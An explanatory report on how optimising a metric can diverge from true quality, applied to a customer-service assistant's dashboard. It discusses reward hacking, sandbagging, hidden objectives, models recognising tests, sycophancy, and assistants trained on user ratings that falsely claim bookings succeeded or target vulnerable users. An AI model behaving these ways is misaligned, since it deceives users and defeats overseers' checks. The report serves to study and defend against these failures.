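With these coefficients, the best number of answers to choose from is about 20. At about 9,500, the top-scoring answer would be no better than one picked at random. Halving *β* would raise the best number to about 9,500, so a fairly small improvement in the scorer can greatly increase how much optimisation it can take before quality falls.

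Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fit, which is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. They also used the curve to identify the kind of failure. If the proxy's errors were only normally distributed noise (the regressional mechanism from the first section), the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to the extremal mechanism, in which the selected answers are unlike those the proxy was trained on.

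The curve for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, has a different shape: *R = d(α − β log d)*. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare optimisation pressure across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when the reference score was plotted against the proxy score. Testers at the company should draw that plot too, since managers see the displayed score, not the KL divergence.

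### What later work changed

The 2022 paper did not find a clear rule for how the amount of data used to train a proxy affects how much optimisation it can tolerate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, deriving that the best achievable gain grows roughly as *√min(log M, K)*, where *M* is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* is well above log *M*, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm.

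They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 8,192 answers to choose from. The gain at the peak closely followed the square root of log *M*. Plain log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain, but growth in proportion to *M* fitted badly. If the square-root form is right, increasing *M* 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The company can make its ranker more robust by having staff label more chats, but the returns shrink quickly.

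Not every curve rises and then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this shape for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrects it by making selection more cautious. But *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that accuracy falls on some datasets and rises steadily on others. Stopping early helps only on the datasets where accuracy falls.

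An average can hide both patterns. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot control, safe completion on one group of tasks fell from 82% with 30 candidate actions to 70% with 75. The study selected that group because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for a perfect scorer. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, but a perfect scorer would have cut them to 4.5%. In most cases, then, the flawed scorer probably lost part of the possible improvement rather than causing a collapse. The customer-service company should plot simple questions and complaints separately.

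A better scorer can keep the two curves together for longer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against AI graders that check answers against a list of criteria, and compared the graders with a reference panel. The stronger grader agreed with the panel 92% of the time, and its scores and the panel's rose together during training. Even so, it was wrong on 15% to 28% of the criteria it newly credited, which is a lower bound because the panel had to be unanimous. Some of the gain can therefore be false even when the two curves rise together.

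Retraining the scorer on fresh judgements as the model changes also helps. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that *k* rounds of retraining add *βd* log *k* to the true score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later evidence of such diminishing returns, and a similar decline in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model to exploit.

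### Weights, selection and prompts

A vendor can optimise a score by training the model's weights, selecting among its outputs, or rewriting its instructions. Wahi compares all three methods. He ran no new experiments on language models, but his small, exact example shows why no ranking of the methods by danger can hold in every case.

In the example, a model has five possible outputs, and their average true value is 0.31 at the start. One scorer overrates two poor, rare outputs. Another overrates the most common output, which is worthless.

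| Method | True value if the scorer overrates rare outputs | True value if it overrates the most common output |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in idealised form | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls from the start |
| Best-of-n selection | Rises to 0.68, then falls to 0.10 | Falls from the start |
| Limited changes to the prompt | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

Limited prompt changes look safe with the first scorer because they can't make the model produce mostly its rarest outputs. With the second scorer, the bad output is already common, so even limited changes can lead the model to favour it. At the company, that output might be a polite message telling the customer to wait.

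Distance from the original behaviour is also an unreliable guide to danger. Wahi gives a case in which one set of options moves about twenty times as far in KL divergence as another but allows a smaller proxy gap, because it moves away from the overrated output. KL does limit the gap's growth to *M√(KL/2)*, where *M* here is the width of the range that contains all the scorer's errors. But the gap can never grow by more than *M* anyway, and for best-of-n the formula's limit exceeds *M* from about 20 answers onwards, so it offers no protection beyond that point.

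Wahi also cites a production system in which a changed prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system's precision at identifying defects had not improved. Limiting the number of edits might not have prevented this, because one line can change behaviour a lot. Readers can inspect a prompt much more easily than a model's weights, but they still have to test its effects.

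The methods can also reinforce each other. A new prompt might make a misleading reply slightly more common, the ranker might then choose that reply often, and the vendor might train the next assistant on the replies the ranker chose. The company therefore has to test the complete system, even if it has already tested each part.

### A diagnostic that failed along with the metric

Some teams add a second score to warn them when the first becomes unreliable. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) show in *Better Call Reward* how this can fail. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, to answer legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. Most of the fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no dropped from 90% to 10.9%.

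Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. They limited responses to 256 tokens and asked for the answer at the end, so longer responses may have been cut off before reaching it. Either way, the reward encouraged the longer responses that caused the problem. They used one model and one training run, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other systems.

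Sahoo and Shenk's diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, was meant to measure how much a response looked like a lawyer's work, whether or not it was correct, but it depended almost entirely on length. Training pushed nearly every response to the top of the scale, so the score could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sahoo and Shenk say that the model gamed the diagnostic too. This is a little strong, because the diagnostic was not part of the reward and its rise could have served as a warning. But anyone who took a high score as a sign of quality would have been badly misled.

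A check on whether citations looked plausible did no better. Sahoo and Shenk's software extracted 12 case names from one set of responses, and all of them passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times and which they take for a memorised pattern. Comparing the reward with the correctness of answers did work, because it used the right answers, which the reward did not. The correlation between reward and correctness was close to zero during training.

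At the company, a warning based on short chats or polite goodbyes would probably fail in the same way, because the ranker already favours both. The warning has to use evidence missing from the ranker's score, such as the staff's assessment of the case.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

An organisation that builds many versions of a model and publishes only the highest score is also doing best-of-n selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they rejected.

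As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the two scores for the same model were within the normal margin of error. It also objects that the paper's simulated gains depend on an arbitrary choice of variance. The paper is inconsistent about these gains, giving about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about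 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as fresh votes arrive.

Much of the disagreement depends on how noisy each score is. The two identical submissions had margins of about 22 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 models implies a standard error of about 5 points, which is reasonable with more votes. Overlapping margins don't refute Singh and colleagues' complaint, because selecting the highest score turns ordinary noise into an advantage.

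Fresh votes remove this luck, and LMArena (2025) now marks a score as preliminary until enough votes have arrived after the model's release. But fresh votes don't correct for what voters mistakenly reward. If voters prefer a chatty style to a correct answer, a provider with 27 variants can find the chattiest, and new votes from similar people will confirm its lead. LMArena claims that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model, but it could also come from a style that voters prefer.

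The customer-service company faces the same problem if its vendor ships the highest-scoring of 20 versions. If all 20 have a true resolution rate of 68% and the vendor measures each on 1,000 chats, the highest score will average about 70.8%, which is above the target. The company should ask how many versions the vendor tried and measure the chosen one again on new chats.

### What the experiment can miss

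The two curves can stay together merely because the reference judgement shares the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out the difference between what a judge prefers and what people want. They mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. At the company, staff who read only the chat would mark the case of the wrongly cancelled hotel room as solved, as the ranker would. The testers can reduce this error by following a sample of cases for 60 days before the staff judge them.

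Testers may also stop too early. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where the worst has a probability of only 2% but gets the highest score from the metric. Under best-of-n selection, average true quality rises from 0.74 with one output to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.47 with 100. A tester who stopped at four would conclude that the metric worked well. A tester who looked at 20 outputs sampled without selection would have a 67% chance of never seeing the bad one.

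Best-of-n also finds only replies that the assistant already writes occasionally. If the assistant writes a particular misleading reply once in a million replies, a search through 400 has a 0.04% chance of including it. Training can make the same reply common, because each small step towards it may earn a slightly higher score.

The company should therefore test at least once with the methods its vendor actually uses, optimise harder than it expects the vendor to, and record the test conditions with the result. In the example, staff who read the chats found that the ranker held up with 16 replies to choose from, but nobody has tested it against a year of retraining by engineers whose bonus depends on the resolution rate.

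## Planting known failures to see what the dashboard misses

Staff who read only the chat would mark the case of the wrongly cancelled hotel room as solved. They can't know how often they make this mistake, because a missed failure looks the same to them as a success. The testers can find out by planting known failures and measuring recall, the fraction of them that the dashboard reports.

### How to plant a failure

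The testers start by sorting failures into classes, each of which should contain cases that the dashboard would catch or miss for the same reason. "Wrong cancellation" is too broad, because the detector can pick up a customer's protest in the chat but has nothing to find if the customer says thank you. The customer-service company's testers divide failures into crude ones, where the harm is obvious from the chat, and subtle ones, where it appears only when someone compares the chat with the booking records.

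Real incidents are good models for planted cases. After several incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had observed, and found that improving on those tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. The dashboard's testers can adapt the hotel case by changing the names, dates and wording. Two experienced employees should then confirm that each case meets their company's definition of a serious incident, because the dashboard may appear to miss a case that the testers wrongly counted as serious.

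A planted case tests only the steps after the point where it enters the measurement chain. If testers add a finished chat to the log, they test the detector, the review team and everything after them, but not whether the software stores chats properly. To test logging, a tester has to play the customer in a live chat with a version of the assistant instructed to make the mistake.

The review team, the vendor's staff and the analysts should not know which cases the testers have planted, or when. One person outside those groups keeps the list. The testers also have to plant cases slowly, because the company normally counts about two serious incidents a week, and ten planted ones in the same week would make reviewers suspicious. At two a week, 60 cases take 30 weeks. Testing the detector alone can be much faster, because the testers can run a copy of it on hundreds of cases in a day.

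For every case, the testers record the last step it reached, how long it took and whether anyone acted on it. For this test, they decide in advance that a case counts as reported only if it appears in the displayed count of serious incidents within 14 days.

Testers should also plant harmless decoys, such as a chat in which a customer swears about the weather. A detector that flagged every chat would have 100% recall, and only decoys or ordinary chats would reveal its false alarms.

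### Protecting customers and staff

Planted cases should use invented customers, test bookings and test payment accounts, so no real customer loses a room or money. The contact details should lead to the testers, who can see whether an employee calls to help. The person who keeps the list of planted cases subtracts them from the incident count before managers use it for any decision. Otherwise, two invented incidents a week could stop the assistant from being allowed to issue refunds.

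Staff should know that the company sometimes plants cases, but not when. Managers should use the results to fix the process, not to discipline the reviewer who happened to receive a difficult case. Planted cases also take time that reviewers could spend on real ones, so testers need to limit the number and be ready to stop the test in an emergency.

Tests that reuse real conversations raise privacy problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI handled them. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models, excluded conversations that users had marked as temporary, automatically removed identifying information, and published only aggregate figures. When a test involves tool use, Williams and colleagues warn against letting an unreleased model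 act on live systems, because the model could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

### What 51 out of 60 means

Suppose the dashboard reports 51 of the 60 planted cases. All figures are illustrative.

| Class | Planted | Reported | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 45 | 45 | 100% | 92–100% |
| Subtle | 15 | 6 | 40% | 20–64% |
| All | 60 | 51 | 85% | 74–92% |

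The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true recall, allowing for luck in which cases the testers happened to write. If *p* is the observed recall and *n* the number of cases, its two ends are

*(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)*

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, *p ± z√[p(1 − p)/n]*, fails for the crude cases. With 45 out of 45 it gives a range of zero width, as if the testers had proved that the dashboard never misses a crude failure.

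The dashboard could still be missing about one crude failure in 15, even if it caught all 45 in the test. If it misses a fraction *q* of crude failures, the chance that it catches 45 in a row is (1 − *q*)⁴⁵, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 6.4%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n* for any reasonably large number of cases *n*, which here gives 3/45, or 6.7%. To support a claim that the dashboard misses fewer than 1%, the testers would need about 300 cases without a miss.

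The overall figure of 85% depends on how many cases of each class the testers planted. If they had planted 15 crude cases and 45 subtle ones, and the dashboard had caught the same share of each, overall recall would have been 55% (33 of 60). A vendor could get a high recall by planting mostly crude cases, so the company should report recall by class.

To estimate recall for real failures, the testers weight each class by its share of those failures. If one-third are crude and two-thirds are subtle, recall is 1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40%, or 60%. Given the uncertainty about subtle cases alone, the true figure could be from about 47% to 76%. Planting another crude case would hardly narrow that range. The testers would need about 90 subtle cases to estimate recall for that class to within ten points either way.

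The dashboard misses most subtle failures and so understates their share, but the company can correct for this. Suppose the dashboard reports nine incidents in a month that weren't planted, five crude and four subtle. Dividing each count by the recall for its class (1 for crude failures, 0.4 for subtle ones) gives an estimate of 5/1 + 4/0.4 = 15 incidents, ten of them subtle. Given the interval for recall on subtle failures, the total could be from about 11 to 25. The calculation assumes that all nine reports are genuine and that planted failures are about as easy to catch as real ones.

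The testers also need to know where the nine missed cases dropped out. Say the detector overlooked six, the review team dismissed two as misunderstandings, and one arrived too late to count. A better detector could then recover at most six. An employee contacted the customer in 34 of the 51 reported cases, so the company's process helped 57% of the planted customers, even though it reported 85% of the cases.

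### Covert tests at airports

Airport security has used planted failures for much longer. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regularly tries to sneak guns and simulated bombs past its own screeners, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Outside inspectors run such tests too. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG, 2017) tested passenger checkpoints and found weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures. Its *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported the same three kinds of weakness in the screening of checked bags. The detailed results of both tests are secret, which is sensible because they could help an attacker, but the public therefore can't calculate recall.

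The main lesson for a dashboard is that problems found by a test may still go unresolved. At a U.S. House hearing in 2019, a member quoted GAO's finding that covert tests had identified nine vulnerabilities since 2015 and that TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. TSA may have taken some steps without completing the formal process, which had no deadlines. After GAO recommended adding some, the department set time frames for key steps, such as assigning someone to lead the work on each vulnerability. GAO had already advised TSA in 2008 to record why screeners failed a test, which is similar to finding the step where a case dropped out before reaching a dashboard.

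Tests can also be poorly chosen. GAO found that TSA was not choosing its tests according to risk, so even a good result might have revealed little about the most serious threats. The House later passed the *Covert Testing and Risk Mitigation Improvement Act of 2019*, a bill that would require TSA to run annual risk-informed tests that "can yield statistically valid data".

CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a more recent case, which followed the government's 2025 decision to let passengers keep their shoes on during screening. After covert tests at checkpoints, investigators questioned whether the equipment could detect threats hidden in footwear, but their classified report stalled inside the department. At the customer-service company, the person who receives the test results should be able to delay granting the refund power and should not have promised it to the board.

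### Testing the oversight with an adversary

Testers can plant only failures they have thought of. To find others, they can ask a red team to look for a misbehaving model that the overseers would rate highly. AI safety researchers call this meta-level adversarial evaluation. The red team targets the whole oversight process, including the people who read cases, and not just the scoring software that the testers attacked earlier.

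In the first section's notation, the red team searches for the state *s* with the lowest true value *G(s)* among those where the proxy *M(s)* still reaches the threshold *c*. If the worst assistant it can build with a displayed resolution rate above 70% really solves 65% of problems, the company can put some trust in the target. If the worst one solves 10%, meeting the target guarantees very little.

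To judge the result, someone has to know for certain that a failure happened, even if the overseers missed it. To make sure of this, the testers can check a sample of cases much more thoroughly than the overseers normally would. They can also use old cases whose outcome is now known and show the overseers only the information available at the time. Or they can choose a harmless stand-in that requires the same steps as the real failure but leaves an unmistakable sign. For the refund power, this could be a payment to a test account that should never receive money. If the red team can't get such a payment past the dashboard, it would probably also catch a real fraud that needs the same steps.

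One objection is that the results may not hold in untested situations, particularly once models become more capable. Supporters reply that the company tests the model it will use, in the setting where it will use it, and repeats the test when either changes, so nobody has to extrapolate from weak models to strong ones. On this view, an evaluation of the current assistant would not count as evidence about a replacement, or about the same assistant with access to refunds.

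This answers much of the objection, but the company still has to assume that the stand-in is about as hard to hide as the real failure, and that the red team has thought of the tricks a model would use. Those assumptions may hold for a wrongly paid refund, which is a clear event, but it is harder to test whether overseers notice advice that is merely worse than it could have been. The method also needs an attacker that tries its best. If the red team trains a model to attack the dashboard and the model holds back, the dashboard will look stronger than it is.

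### Blind searches for planted behaviour

Researchers have also planted failures inside models to see whether auditors can find them. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked teams to find the objective without telling them what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. All four teams examined the same model, so the result shows how teams differed on one failure, and 75% is not an estimate of the share of hidden objectives that auditors find.

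*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise, led by AISI. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on a test. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless decoys, some of which had odd habits such as switching languages. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made any of the models. A referee enforced the rules and judged the answers. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident about each sandbagger and no more than 50% confident about each decoy, with evidence the referee could follow.

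After 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had given all three decoys at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, and the only model it recommended deploying was a sandbagger. In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It recognised that sandbagger because the model's scores rose sharply after training on a single correct example, and it finished with two of the five classified correctly.

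The decoys mattered because a suspicious blue team would have looked much better than it was if the red team had supplied only sandbaggers. Taylor and colleagues stress that they can't estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single blue team. The Wilson interval for two out of five runs from about 12% to 77%, and even that range assumes the five models were a random sample, but the red team designed them to be difficult.

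*AuditBench* replaces human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers can repeat the search many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, each in four versions of a model, giving 56 models, all trained not to admit what they did. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is generous.

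The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. Success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest kind of model to 22.2% for the hardest. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to catch than those that had learned it from examples.

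Overall recall also hid differences between classes. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries of tests by another auditing program, the agent found undue deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own. If the customer-service company adds a second detector, it should measure recall again for every class, including those the first detector handled well.

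### Whether planted cases resemble real ones

A recall of 40% for planted subtle cases is useful only if real subtle cases are about as hard to catch, and they could be easier or harder. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops on its own. Taylor and colleagues, however, think their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident, because the red team trained them directly to sandbag.

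Realism can also change which failures a test finds. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, studied automated audits in which one model invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the model under test. In the standard audits, the requests were often openly harmful, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them. When the researchers made the audits more realistic, harmful requests appeared inside routine work, and it complied with more of them. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the realistic audits. Much of its worrying behaviour in the standard audits had been drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after a blatant provocation, and the realistic audits no longer contained such provocations. Unrealistic tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

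Making a case more realistic can also remove the failure it was meant to contain. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how closely each audit followed its original purpose, and the score for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company's testers should recheck every case after rewriting it to sound natural.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

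A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness next to every safety result.

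If testers insert a finished chat that already contains the assistant's mistake, it doesn't matter whether the assistant would recognise the test. But a reviewer or a detector built on a language model might notice that the chat is artificial and treat it differently. If a tester instead plays a customer to see whether the assistant makes mistakes by itself, the assistant may be more careful than it would be with a real customer if it recognises the test.

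Using real conversations makes tests much harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and the rate for replayed conversations was close to that.

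A realistic software environment can also help. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran models inside the software that programmers use with them and repeatedly rewrote each step of the audit. On every model they tested, this combination fooled the model more often than either method alone. But when they recreated real programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the genuine transcript as more realistic more than 80% of the time.

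The customer-service company can make a realistic planted failure by taking an old chat, removing the customer's details, and changing one fact, such as which booking the assistant cancelled. The current assistant should write any new replies. Li and colleagues found that how realistic a conversation seemed depended partly on which model had written it, so replies from a different model could reveal the test.

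Replaying old chats can also show what a new version of the assistant is likely to do, but it can badly underestimate particular failures. Williams and colleagues studied a failure in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the real one.

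Rare failures may not appear in a replay. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The company has about 100,000 conversations a year. If it replayed all of them and found no serious failure, the true rate could still be three a year, by the rule of three.

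## Looking for harm that the dashboard does not count

A company can do well on tests with planted failures and replayed chats and still hurt people in ways it does not measure. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, and the company published an unusually full account of how the problem got past its checks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the company ran before it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Offline evaluations scored a new version on prepared questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talked to it, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up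 and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they used it.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores a model is trained to raise. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI acknowledged could put people's mental health at risk.

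OpenAI's figures did not show the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody specifically reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not yet become part of the launch process.

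OpenAI weighed good figures against a few testers' unease, and released the update because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

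OpenAI has called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process and to block launches over problems with things like deception, reliability and personality, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to publish the known limitations of each update. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

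### What a review could have caught

Using information OpenAI had before the launch, a reviewer could have found the most serious weakness without talking to the model. The new training signal rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and the A/B test also counted them. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do better on both, so the test could not independently check the training. The reviewer could also have compared the Model Spec with the list of launch evaluations, both available to OpenAI by then, and seen that none of the evaluations covered sycophancy.

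The view that the testers' unease should have stopped the update is partly hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often testers felt similar unease about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had doubts about one harmless update in three, a rule that any doubt blocks a launch would hold back a third of the harmless ones. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, points out that slightly odd models are common and that the cause can be very hard to find. He estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of measured signals, most of them good. He also rejects some colleagues' suspicion that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

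A reviewer could not have known how strongly the new reward would affect the model either. Lambert thinks the model probably over-optimised the reward, but OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed. A good review might have led to a specific test and a short delay. For instance, testers could have written 200 requests for advice, each in two versions that differed only in what the user hoped to hear, and counted how often the model's advice changed to match.

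### Training on users' approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had described how training on user feedback could go wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, another language model decided how they would rate its answers, and training made well-rated answers more likely.

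In one setting, which was close to the customer-service company's business, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure. During training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of booking, or to carry on as if it had never tried. The traveller who arrived to find no hotel room had received a similar false assurance, and the dashboard counted his case as resolved.

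In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as drug use, and only some of them would reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If 2% of the company's customers were like this, a reviewer who read 100 random chats would have a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs.

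Williams and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A standard sycophancy benchmark might therefore have missed the problem with GPT-4o too, although GPT-4o's flattery seems to have been much less selective and so easier to find.

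The attempted repairs had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. In the booking setting, the researchers used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

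These experiments involved no real users, so in 2024 they showed only what could happen. The descriptions of vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible, though the assistant still targeted them when the researchers removed that clue. OpenAI later added user feedback to GPT-4o's training and released an update that was more sycophantic. But it has not separated the effect of the feedback from that of the other changes, and its account gives no evidence that the model targeted particular users.

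### Winning comparisons with more false claims

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied competition for an audience. El and Zou had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner. A second training method also taught the model to predict the reasons the simulated people gave.

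El and Zou then compared each trained model with the original on new examples. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the source material for false or harmful content. This check was not used in training, so it could reveal harm that the audience's votes did not. The table gives results for the second training method.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the original model | Kind of harm | Messages with that harm, before and after training |
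|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but false claims increased in five of the six rows. A company that tracked only how often its messages won would have seen an improvement in every row.

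The effect looks larger in the paper's headline figures than in its table. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation comes from the Qwen row, where it amounts to about three more messages in every hundred containing disinformation. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and "sales" means comparisons won, not purchases.

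Some checks support the findings. When real people compared pitches from the trained and original Llama models, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. Human labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 sampled messages. But when El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the harm was less consistent. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric in elections by an average of 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

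The main comparison is also with untrained models. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the harm came from competition and how much from retraining in general. The experiments are good evidence that a higher win rate can come with more false claims, but weaker evidence that it usually will.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel, examined how BP managed safety at its five American refineries. It found that BP had relied mainly on injury rates and had assumed that because they were improving, it was also controlling the risk of a major accident.

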